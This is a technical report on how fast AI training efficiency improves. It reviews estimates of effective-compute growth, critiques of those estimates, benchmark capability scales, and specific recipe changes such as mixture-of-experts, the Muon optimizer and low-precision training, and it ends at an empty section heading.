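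Hernandez and Brown then combined the gain in efficiency with the growth in compute. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times more compute than those of 2012, and the best network of 2018 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to match its performance. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The gains multiply because better methods reduce the operations needed for a given result, whatever the size of the training run. The product is an estimate of how much more compute researchers would have needed to reach the results of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012 with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas.

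Nobody trained those scaled-up 2012 models, so the figure is speculative. Hernandez and Brown thought it was probably too low, because their method measures gains only after a capability first appears and so misses the ideas that made the capability feasible. They reckoned that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did.

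### A growth rate for language models

Estimating a general rate of progress from a single performance threshold is risky. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that in computer vision, the estimated rate can vary by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one. Early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, so better algorithms appear to explain nearly all the progress.

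Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one formula to many models, so they did not have to choose a threshold. They collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. About 231 of these had all the necessary information: publication date, number of parameters, number of training tokens, and perplexity on one of three standard test texts (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank). The models date from 2012 to 2023. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

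The team took the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data become more effective each year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A model trained on D tokens in year t learns as much as a model from the reference date would learn from D × e^(g_D × t) tokens.

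The growth rate comes from dividing the effect of a year's progress by the effect of doubling the data. Suppose that doubling the data lowers the last term by 4% among models of the same date, and that the last term is also 4% lower in models published a year later with the same amount of data. A year of progress is then worth a doubling of the data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates for parameters and data add up. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

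Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by repeatedly leaving out one model, fitting the rest, and predicting the omitted one. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test text and drops the irreducible loss E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. In this version, effective compute doubles every 6.1 months at constant training compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from different versions gives a doubling time of 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

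The main estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. This is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, which later work usually rounds to threefold, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

If extended from 2014 to 2023, the central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 58% of that growth, or 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten.

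The team also took particular pairs of models and split the drop in loss from one to the other between scaling and algorithms. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms for the rest. Better use of data explains about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues doubt that slower innovation explains the difference, because they found no fall in the rate of algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared. They think developers increased compute faster than methods improved.

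The gain from the transformer was equivalent to using about 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

There are good reasons to distrust the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. Some methods may also work well only in large models. If so, modern training methods would save much less compute at the scale of 2014. Developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in the data. The team also could not distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

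### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that everyone training a model at a given date has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this assumption is hard to believe and can bias the result in either direction.

If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to the data. This makes β, the benefit of more data, look too large. The growth rate is the yearly drop in the logarithm of the loss, divided by β, so progress looks too slow. If a lab with better methods instead collects less data because it can beat its rivals without more, β looks too small and progress too fast.

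Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. The true growth rate in the simulation was 45% a year. The estimate averaged 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a lab's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These averages depend on how much the simulated labs differ in the quality of their methods, which Whitfill had to assume.

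Whitfill also argued that the published rate may be too high. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If β is nine times too small and the yearly drop is right, progress is overstated by a factor of nine. Correcting the whole rate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument. Anson Ho called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

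The factor of nine is probably too large, though, because Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, E. Whether the cause is more data or a year of better methods, total loss falls by a smaller percentage than reducible loss. Omitting E therefore shrinks both β and the yearly drop, but changes their ratio much less. So at least part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 has no bearing on the rate of progress. Whitfill's main point still holds for almost any estimate based on finished models, because labs choose their compute knowing how good their methods are. Whitfill suggests experiments that vary compute and methods separately.

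### Effective compute in forecasts

Forecasters adopted effective compute because it reduces several trends to one number. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time. Cotra assumed that this requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and estimated when developers could afford to meet it. The median estimate was around 2050. Scott Alexander, a writer cited by Epoch AI, later argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in software. Cotra had reduced the estimate of software progress partly because researchers may make faster progress on benchmarks than on real work.

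In 2023, Tom Davidson included effective compute in an economy-wide model of AI takeoff, the transition to AI that can do all cognitive work. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of tasks, including research that raises efficiency further, so the growth rate of software is an output of the model as well as an input. Davidson made a downward adjustment similar to Cotra's.

How fast effective compute grows depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold.

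| Years from now | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, efficiency 3× a year | Effective compute, efficiency 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

Doubling yearly efficiency growth from threefold to sixfold makes effective compute eight times larger after three years. Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. Growth in compute alone would provide that in 6.6 years. Adding threefold efficiency growth would shorten the time to 3.7 years, and sixfold growth to 2.9 years.

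The efficiency rate also determines how much of the progress would continue if investment stopped growing. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency supplies 44% of the growth in the slower case and 56% in the faster one. The fourfold growth in compute is a little below the recent trend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as developers used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. These calculations assume that an efficiency gain is the same size at every scale, but later experiments suggest this may not be true.

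### From loss to benchmark scores

Forecasters want to know what a model will be able to do rather than how well it predicts text. Developers can forecast a model's loss, the measure of its text prediction, before they train it, but its score on a particular exam is much harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the way researchers score multiple-choice questions.

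Scoring starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability is the same kind of quantity as the loss. The next step compares this probability with those of the other answer choices and ignores everything else the model could have written. The model gets one point if the correct answer has the highest probability of the choices and none otherwise.

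Performance becomes less predictable over these steps. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After that probability was compared with those of the other answers, only 40% of questions had a correlation that strong, and the final step lowered the correlations further.

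Wrong answers make accuracy hard to forecast. Suppose more training raises a model's probability for the right answer from 2% to 4%, as the scaling law implied, but also raises it for a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. A forecast would have to cover both probabilities. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability, barely helped because that score also depends on the wrong answers.

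### A common scale for benchmarks

Much of this irregularity averages out over many questions and benchmarks. But benchmarks have a limited range. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, and most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper written with researchers at Google DeepMind, puts different benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s:

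score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is small for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

The researchers fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models with at least four scores. Because the formula depends only on differences, they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. They would score about 23% and 88% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link their benchmarks.

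The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the same method to continuously updated data and uses a different scale. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mid-September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. A single score can't show differences in what models are good at. In the original data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

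The fit uses no information about compute. Even so, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute when developers train several sizes of model with the same recipe:

c = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability additional compute adds, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Epoch AI estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

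For a fixed recipe, this relates capability to loss. With the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. That increase would add about 0.65 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The calculation is rough because both the scaling exponent and k are uncertain.

Epoch AI used k to calculate b for every model with a known amount of training compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, this is equivalent to compute growing by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year. Frontier capability as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.25 units for growth in compute. At the same value of k, 0.25 units corresponds to 4.5-fold growth a year, close to the actual growth rate of training compute.

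The sixfold figure is based on only 12 Llama models, and k varies a lot between generations. The first two generations give efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, because its k is low and better methods must therefore account for more of the observed progress. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1- to 50-fold. The method also assumes that new recipes raise b and do not change k, which the team did not have enough data to test.

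### Catch-up and frontier progress

Once a model has reached some level of performance, other developers usually learn to reach it with less compute. The rate at which the required compute falls is called catch-up progress, and it determines how soon a smaller company can match a leading lab's current models. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models would improve with better methods if training compute stayed the same. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain measures catch-up progress, because AlexNet had already reached the target accuracy. Their 7.5-million-fold estimate used a catch-up rate as a stand-in for frontier progress.

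Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could imitate it. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but we can't infer from it how much compute the next new capability will need.

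One of the highest recent estimates, by Aaron Scher, is for catch-up. It uses models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For a series of index scores, Scher tracked the least training compute used to reach each score to date and fitted a line to the decline. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the better-documented scores was 57-fold.

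Critics first objected that two models with unusually heavy training compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The main critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, because the declines at individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

Short gaps between models can produce such absurd values. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The difference probably arose because xAI, which makes Grok, used more compute than it needed, not because methods improved fivefold in a month.

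A further objection is that newer models get better scores partly by generating more tokens per question. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, used about 11 times less training compute, and did better on benchmarks, which implies an efficiency gain of about 47-fold a year. But it generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the same tests, and running them cost roughly ten times as much, which offsets part of the saving in training. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress further.

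Scher also doubted the 57-fold figure and gave a best guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Scher and the main critic each forecast how far the compute needed for one score would fall in the next year. Scher predicted 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold. They disagreed more about how far to trust the method than about the likely rate.

| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Quantity measured |
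|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Least compute to match AlexNet |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Compute for a given loss, pretraining only |
| Epoch AI, with the capability scale | Most capable language models up to 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | Compute for a given capability |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× | Least compute to match an earlier benchmark score |

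Rates should be higher for benchmarks than for loss, because benchmark scores also benefit from improvements in the later stages of training. The same researchers can get different estimates from similar data. When the Rosetta Stone team tracked the least compute needed to reach a given capability, much as Scher did, they got a median of about tenfold, with individual values from 2- to 400-fold.

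Comparing single models gives lower numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, and Epoch AI infers from this a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's best guess in 2026, counting all stages of training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The evidence that efficiency grows several-fold a year is decent, but it is not enough to choose between threefold and tenfold. For the developer in the earlier example, threefold would mean 12-fold growth in effective compute, and tenfold would mean 40-fold growth.

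### The falling price of an answer

Epoch AI also tracks how much it costs to use a model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, an exam with PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents a question.

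This 13-fold rate measures change in the cost of an answer, not in training efficiency, so multiplying it by the growth in training compute would be a mistake. The cost of an answer depends on the size of the model, the number of tokens it generates, the price of chips and the seller's profit margin. Overtraining can move the two measures in opposite directions, because it uses more training compute to make each answer cheaper.

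The price of training can also fall by a different factor than the number of operations it requires. Hernandez and Brown noted that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate image classifier than AlexNet, had fallen tenfold. In a public contest, the dollar cost of training a network to that accuracy fell 184-fold, because chips improved, cloud computing became cheaper and engineers kept the chips busier.

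*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these influences on the price of answers. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. The decline was about threefold a year when the paper included only open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the threefold estimate beside Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three numbers are close but don't confirm one another, because the threefold fall in price measures the efficiency of answering questions, while Ho and colleagues measured the efficiency of training.

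## How training recipes were made more efficient, 2017 to 2026

Estimates based on finished models suggest that training becomes several times more efficient each year, but they do not show which changes are responsible. The leading open models of 2026 are still recognizably transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers have since replaced or adjusted nearly every part of it, and most of these changes save well under half the compute on their own.

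### How developers measure a change

Developers test new ideas on small models before committing to a full run, such as the one in which Microsoft trained the base model of its MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the routine in unusual detail:

1. Train a "ladder" of models of increasing size with the current recipe, keeping their proportions and the number of tokens per parameter the same.
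2. Fit a scaling law, L = E + A × C^(−α), to their losses.
3. Make one change to the recipe and train models of several sizes again.
4. Use the fitted law to calculate how much compute the old recipe would need to reach each new model's loss. Divide this by the compute the new model used, which gives the multiplier.
5. Plot the multiplier against compute, and prefer changes whose benefit persists as models grow.
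6. Add the successful changes to the recipe, build a new ladder and start again.

For example, suppose the old recipe has a reducible loss of 0.50 at 10²¹ FLOP and an exponent of 0.15, and the new recipe gets 0.48 with the same compute. The old recipe would need (0.50/0.48)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.31 times as much compute to match it. At 10²³ FLOP, the old recipe's reducible loss is 0.25. If the new recipe's is 0.24, the compute multiplier is still about 1.31. A researcher who looked only at the gap in loss, which shrank from 0.02 to 0.01, would wrongly think that half of the benefit had disappeared.

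An earlier Microsoft experiment shows why the multiplier needs checking at several sizes. The team compared two mixtures of training data, one with about 50% code and one with much more science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on scientific text, as expected. The team then trained one large model on each mixture, with 23 billion active parameters (those that process each token) and about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led on scientific text at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway through training. Microsoft AI suspects that two repetitive sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other, helped the small models but had too little variety for the large one.

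Small tests are still useful. *DataDecide* compared 25 collections of training text by training models of different sizes on each. The better of two collections at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion about 80% of the time. But about one choice in five was wrong, even though the larger models were less than seven times the size.

### Mixture-of-experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

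The router is a small layer that scores every expert for the incoming token and picks those with the highest scores. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that a single training run adjusts the experts from the first step. Despite their name, they aren't models trained separately in different subjects. The router can easily start sending most tokens to a few experts, which then learn more and receive even more tokens while the others stop learning. Developers prevent this by adjusting the router's scores to spread the tokens more evenly.

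An MoE model can store much more than a dense model that does the same number of operations per token. MAI-Thinking-1's base model has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion for each token, so it needs about 28 times less compute per token than a dense model with as many parameters. The dense model would probably predict text better, however, which would make the MoE model's compute multiplier lower than 28.

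Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the multiplier with more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. It grew as a power law when they activated a smaller share of the experts, and also grew with training compute. It was highest when each expert's inner layer was about a quarter to a sixth as wide as the model itself.

Their formula predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. To test it, they trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active) and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute (0.85/6.1).

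The dense model used more compute than it needed to reach its loss, because it trained on 164 tokens per parameter. According to the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, a dense model with about 14 billion parameters could reach the same loss with a third less compute. But the MoE model also trained on far more tokens per parameter than was optimal for it, so the true multiplier could be higher or lower than 7. The best split of compute between model size and training text differs between the two designs. At 10²² FLOP, according to the fits by Tian and colleagues, the best MoE model trains on 1.8 times as much text as the best dense model.

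Making a model with experts sparser also helps, though less than the initial switch from a dense model to one with experts. Sparsity is the total number of experts divided by the number active. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025) contains notes on the technical report for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to these notes, a sparsity of 48 reached the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than 16, and 1.15 times less than 32. Microsoft compared models with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts, all with eight active. The table converts both sets of results into the gain from each increase in sparsity.

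| Developer | Change in sparsity | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 8 to 16 | 1.22 |
| Moonshot | 16 to 32 | 1.21 |
| Moonshot | 32 to 48 | 1.15 |
| Microsoft | 32 to 64 | 1.19 |
| Microsoft | 64 to 128 | 1.14 |

The two developers agree fairly well that doubling the number of experts improves a model about as much as using 1.2 times the compute. Microsoft's figures are averages over many kinds of text. Going from 32 to 64 experts gave a multiplier of 1.21 on general knowledge but only 1.09 on multilingual text, so the multiplier depends on what the developer tests.

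The measured efficiency of an MoE model also depends on whether we count operations or training time. The model must keep all its experts in memory, and chips must send each token to whichever chip holds the right expert. Microsoft puts experts in every second layer. It tried putting them in every layer, with one shared expert that processes every token. This had an efficiency multiplier of 1.03 measured by operations but 0.82 measured by training time, so Microsoft kept the alternating layout.

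The gains also depended on each other, as Gundlach and colleagues had found when they measured a transformer's components one at a time. Removing the shared expert lowered the every-layer design's multiplier from 1.03 to 0.94, but in the alternating design the shared expert brought little or no benefit.

Better software can recover some of the lost time. The commentary *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a version in which Microsoft increased the number of experts from 192 to 512 and made other large changes. Training speed fell from 22% to 16% of the chips' theoretical maximum, then rose to 20% after more than twenty optimizations. A developer who judged new designs only by training time would tend to reject them before anyone had written fast code for them.

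### Smaller changes to the network and its task

Developers have also replaced many of the transformer's smaller parts. RMSNorm keeps the values inside the network at a steady size by dividing them by their root mean square. It is simpler than the original method because it doesn't subtract the average first. SwiGLU changes the feed-forward network so that one set of values controls how much of another passes through. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates the values that attention compares by an angle based on each token's position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens.

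Microsoft AI uses all three but leaves out position encoding in the layers where attention covers the whole text, because this worked about as well and was more efficient. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, has no position encoding at all, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The compute multiplier may undervalue such changes, because a component that prevents a large run from failing can have a multiplier close to 1 on a small run that would have succeeded anyway. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that most of the efficiency gain from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, but argues that work on models mainly allowed developers to use more compute. Without that work, large runs would become unstable or run out of memory.

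A developer can also change what the model has to predict. In Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026), a model reads and predicts groups of neighboring tokens during the first 20% to 40% of training. The method reached a given loss two to three times faster than ordinary training, with the same number of operations per step. In the main comparison, each model had 10 billion parameters, of which 1 billion were active. The new method saved compute but needed nearly twice as much text, 2 trillion tokens compared with 1.05 trillion for ordinary training.

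### Settings for models too large to tune

A training recipe includes settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and batch size. Choosing them poorly can waste as much compute as a good new method saves. Developers can try dozens of values on a small model but not at full scale, and the best values change as models grow.

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, rescales a network so that developers can find the best settings on a narrow model and reuse them on a wide one. Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs. If the layer is twice as wide, the sum has twice as many terms, and adjusting every parameter by the same amount as before shifts the output about twice as far. With an optimizer such as AdamW, muP therefore halves the learning rate for these parameters when the width doubles. It also adjusts their starting values.

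The alternative is to find the best settings at several small scales and extrapolate. Tian and colleagues did this for MoE models:

learning rate = 1.1576 × C^(−0.1529)

batch size in tokens = 0.0694 × C^0.3644

With 100 times the compute, the best learning rate halves and the best batch size becomes 5.4 times larger. The team fitted these rules on runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and found that they also predicted good settings at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers need to extrapolate much further. Microsoft's 30-trillion-token run used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 20,000 times the compute at which the team checked its predictions.

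Neither method is clearly better. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for small models, uses muP. The open research project Marin also tried muP but found it "not worth it" compared with its own rule of thumb (*Selected Experiment Reports*).

### Muon against AdamW

The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It therefore updates parameters with large gradients and those with small gradients by similar amounts.

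Muon works on whole matrices of parameters. A matrix's gradient combines many patterns of change, and a few usually dominate. Suppose one pattern has a strength of 100 and another has a strength of 1. A step in proportion to the gradient would almost ignore the second pattern. Muon gives both about the same strength, using a short series of matrix multiplications called a Newton–Schulz iteration. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute developed an improved algorithm for Muon called Polar Express. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes Muon as "poised to be the new standard".

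Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of this advantage to badly tuned baselines. Several of these papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast.

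Using the same settings for every optimizer does not make a comparison fair, because their best settings differ. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned eleven optimizers separately. For each one, they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this for models with 130 to 520 million parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. As the search required more compute, they limited it to the settings whose best values changed with scale. They then extrapolated the settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003 over the extrapolated settings.

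They then fitted a curve to AdamW's loss against the amount of training text and used it to calculate how much text AdamW would need to match each rival. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, all worked on whole matrices. Their advantage was largest at 130 million parameters. It was about 1.3-fold for models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

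These ratios compare the number of tokens, so they leave out the time taken by Muon's extra calculations. Those calculations can make each step up to 10% slower even in a good implementation, which would cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. The 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for those trained with AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

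The ranking of optimizers also depends on how long training lasts. Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of text, but Soap and Kron did better at eight times that amount. The loss curves of two optimizers can also cross more than once during training as the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may not have the lower loss at the end.

The prediction for 7 billion parameters is a long extrapolation from a small difference, and some developers of much larger models have chosen Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified Muon called MuonClip, without sudden jumps in loss. The lab chose Muon because it had substantially outperformed AdamW in smaller experiments with the same compute. This run shows that Muon can be stable at this scale, but not how much compute it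 saved. Microsoft, however, used AdamW for MAI-Thinking-1.

Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Another benchmark ranked Muon below two variants of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to that study's small batches, which had at most 100,000 tokens in its most carefully tuned experiments, while their own had at least 400,000. Microsoft's batches contained 134 million tokens, so both benchmarks are far from the conditions of a large run. There is good evidence that Muon saves compute in small models, but its multiplier at the frontier is still uncertain.

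### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon became widely known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants race to train a small language model, originally with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes by 2025.

Each entrant in the contest starts from the current record, so a new idea has to improve on a recipe that many people have already optimized. A full run takes minutes, so others can easily check it. But the 15-fold reduction in time is not a compute multiplier, because part of it comes from writing faster code and keeping the chips busier.

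Testing at a single model size also can't show whether a gain holds in larger models, which Microsoft's ladder was designed to check. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of the best optimizers was largest at 130 million parameters, almost exactly the size used in the contest. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company developing AI coding agents, praises the speedruns for their fast feedback but reports that many improvements to tiny models did not help big ones. Magic could also remove some features found in most language models without harming performance at large scale.

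### Fewer bits per number

Computers store numbers with limited precision. The FP32 format uses 32 bits and can represent more than eight million values between 1 and 2. BF16, which uses 16 bits, can represent 128. FP8 uses 8 bits, and its more precise version has eight values in that range (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on). Numbers with fewer bits take less memory and are quicker to move, and chips built for FP8 can typically do twice as many operations a second with it as with BF16.

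Rounding in low-precision formats can erase small changes. Adding 0.001 to 1 in BF16 gives 1, because the next larger number BF16 can represent is about 1.008. A parameter stored this way could receive thousands of small adjustments in the same direction without changing. Developers therefore use low precision only where rounding does little harm.

Training involves three matrix multiplications that take about the same amount of compute, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Microsoft AI, for example, uses FP8 for the forward multiplication and for the one that passes gradients back through the network. It uses BF16 for the one that calculates the parameters' gradients, and adds up the results in FP32. Before converting numbers to FP8, it rescales them to fit the format's narrow range, based on the largest values in the previous 1,024 steps. The router's scores and several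 other sensitive values stay in FP32.

If FP8 doubles the speed of two of the three multiplications, the total time for all three falls from 3 units to 2, a 1.5-fold speed-up at best. Low precision does not raise the compute multiplier, because the number of operations stays the same, and it can lower the multiplier if rounding errors increase the loss. Marin found that training with 8-bit integers was much faster on suitable chips, but might take longer to reach a given loss except early in training.

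In other cases, low precision helps mainly after pretraining. Moonshot prepared Kimi K3 to run with 4-bit parameters by simulating the rounding from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that the model could learn to tolerate it (Kimi, 2026).

### A 2.5-fold gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after K2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), improvements to the network, training methods and data together made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than K2, a gain close to the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

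The single figure does not show how much each change contributed, but some of the changes can't explain much of it. K3 activates 16 of 896 experts for each token, a sparsity of 56 compared with K2's 48. If doubling the sparsity improves efficiency by a factor of 1.2, this increase improves it by only about 4%. Raschka observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of the new components, including the replacement for most of the attention layers, are there to make the finished model more efficient to run. The exception is attention residuals, which let a layer draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers. K3 also has a new version of Muon that treats each part of the attention step separately.

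A 2.5-fold gain does not require any large breakthrough. Ten independent changes that each make training 10% more efficient would multiply to 2.6-fold.

### Magic's fiftyfold claim

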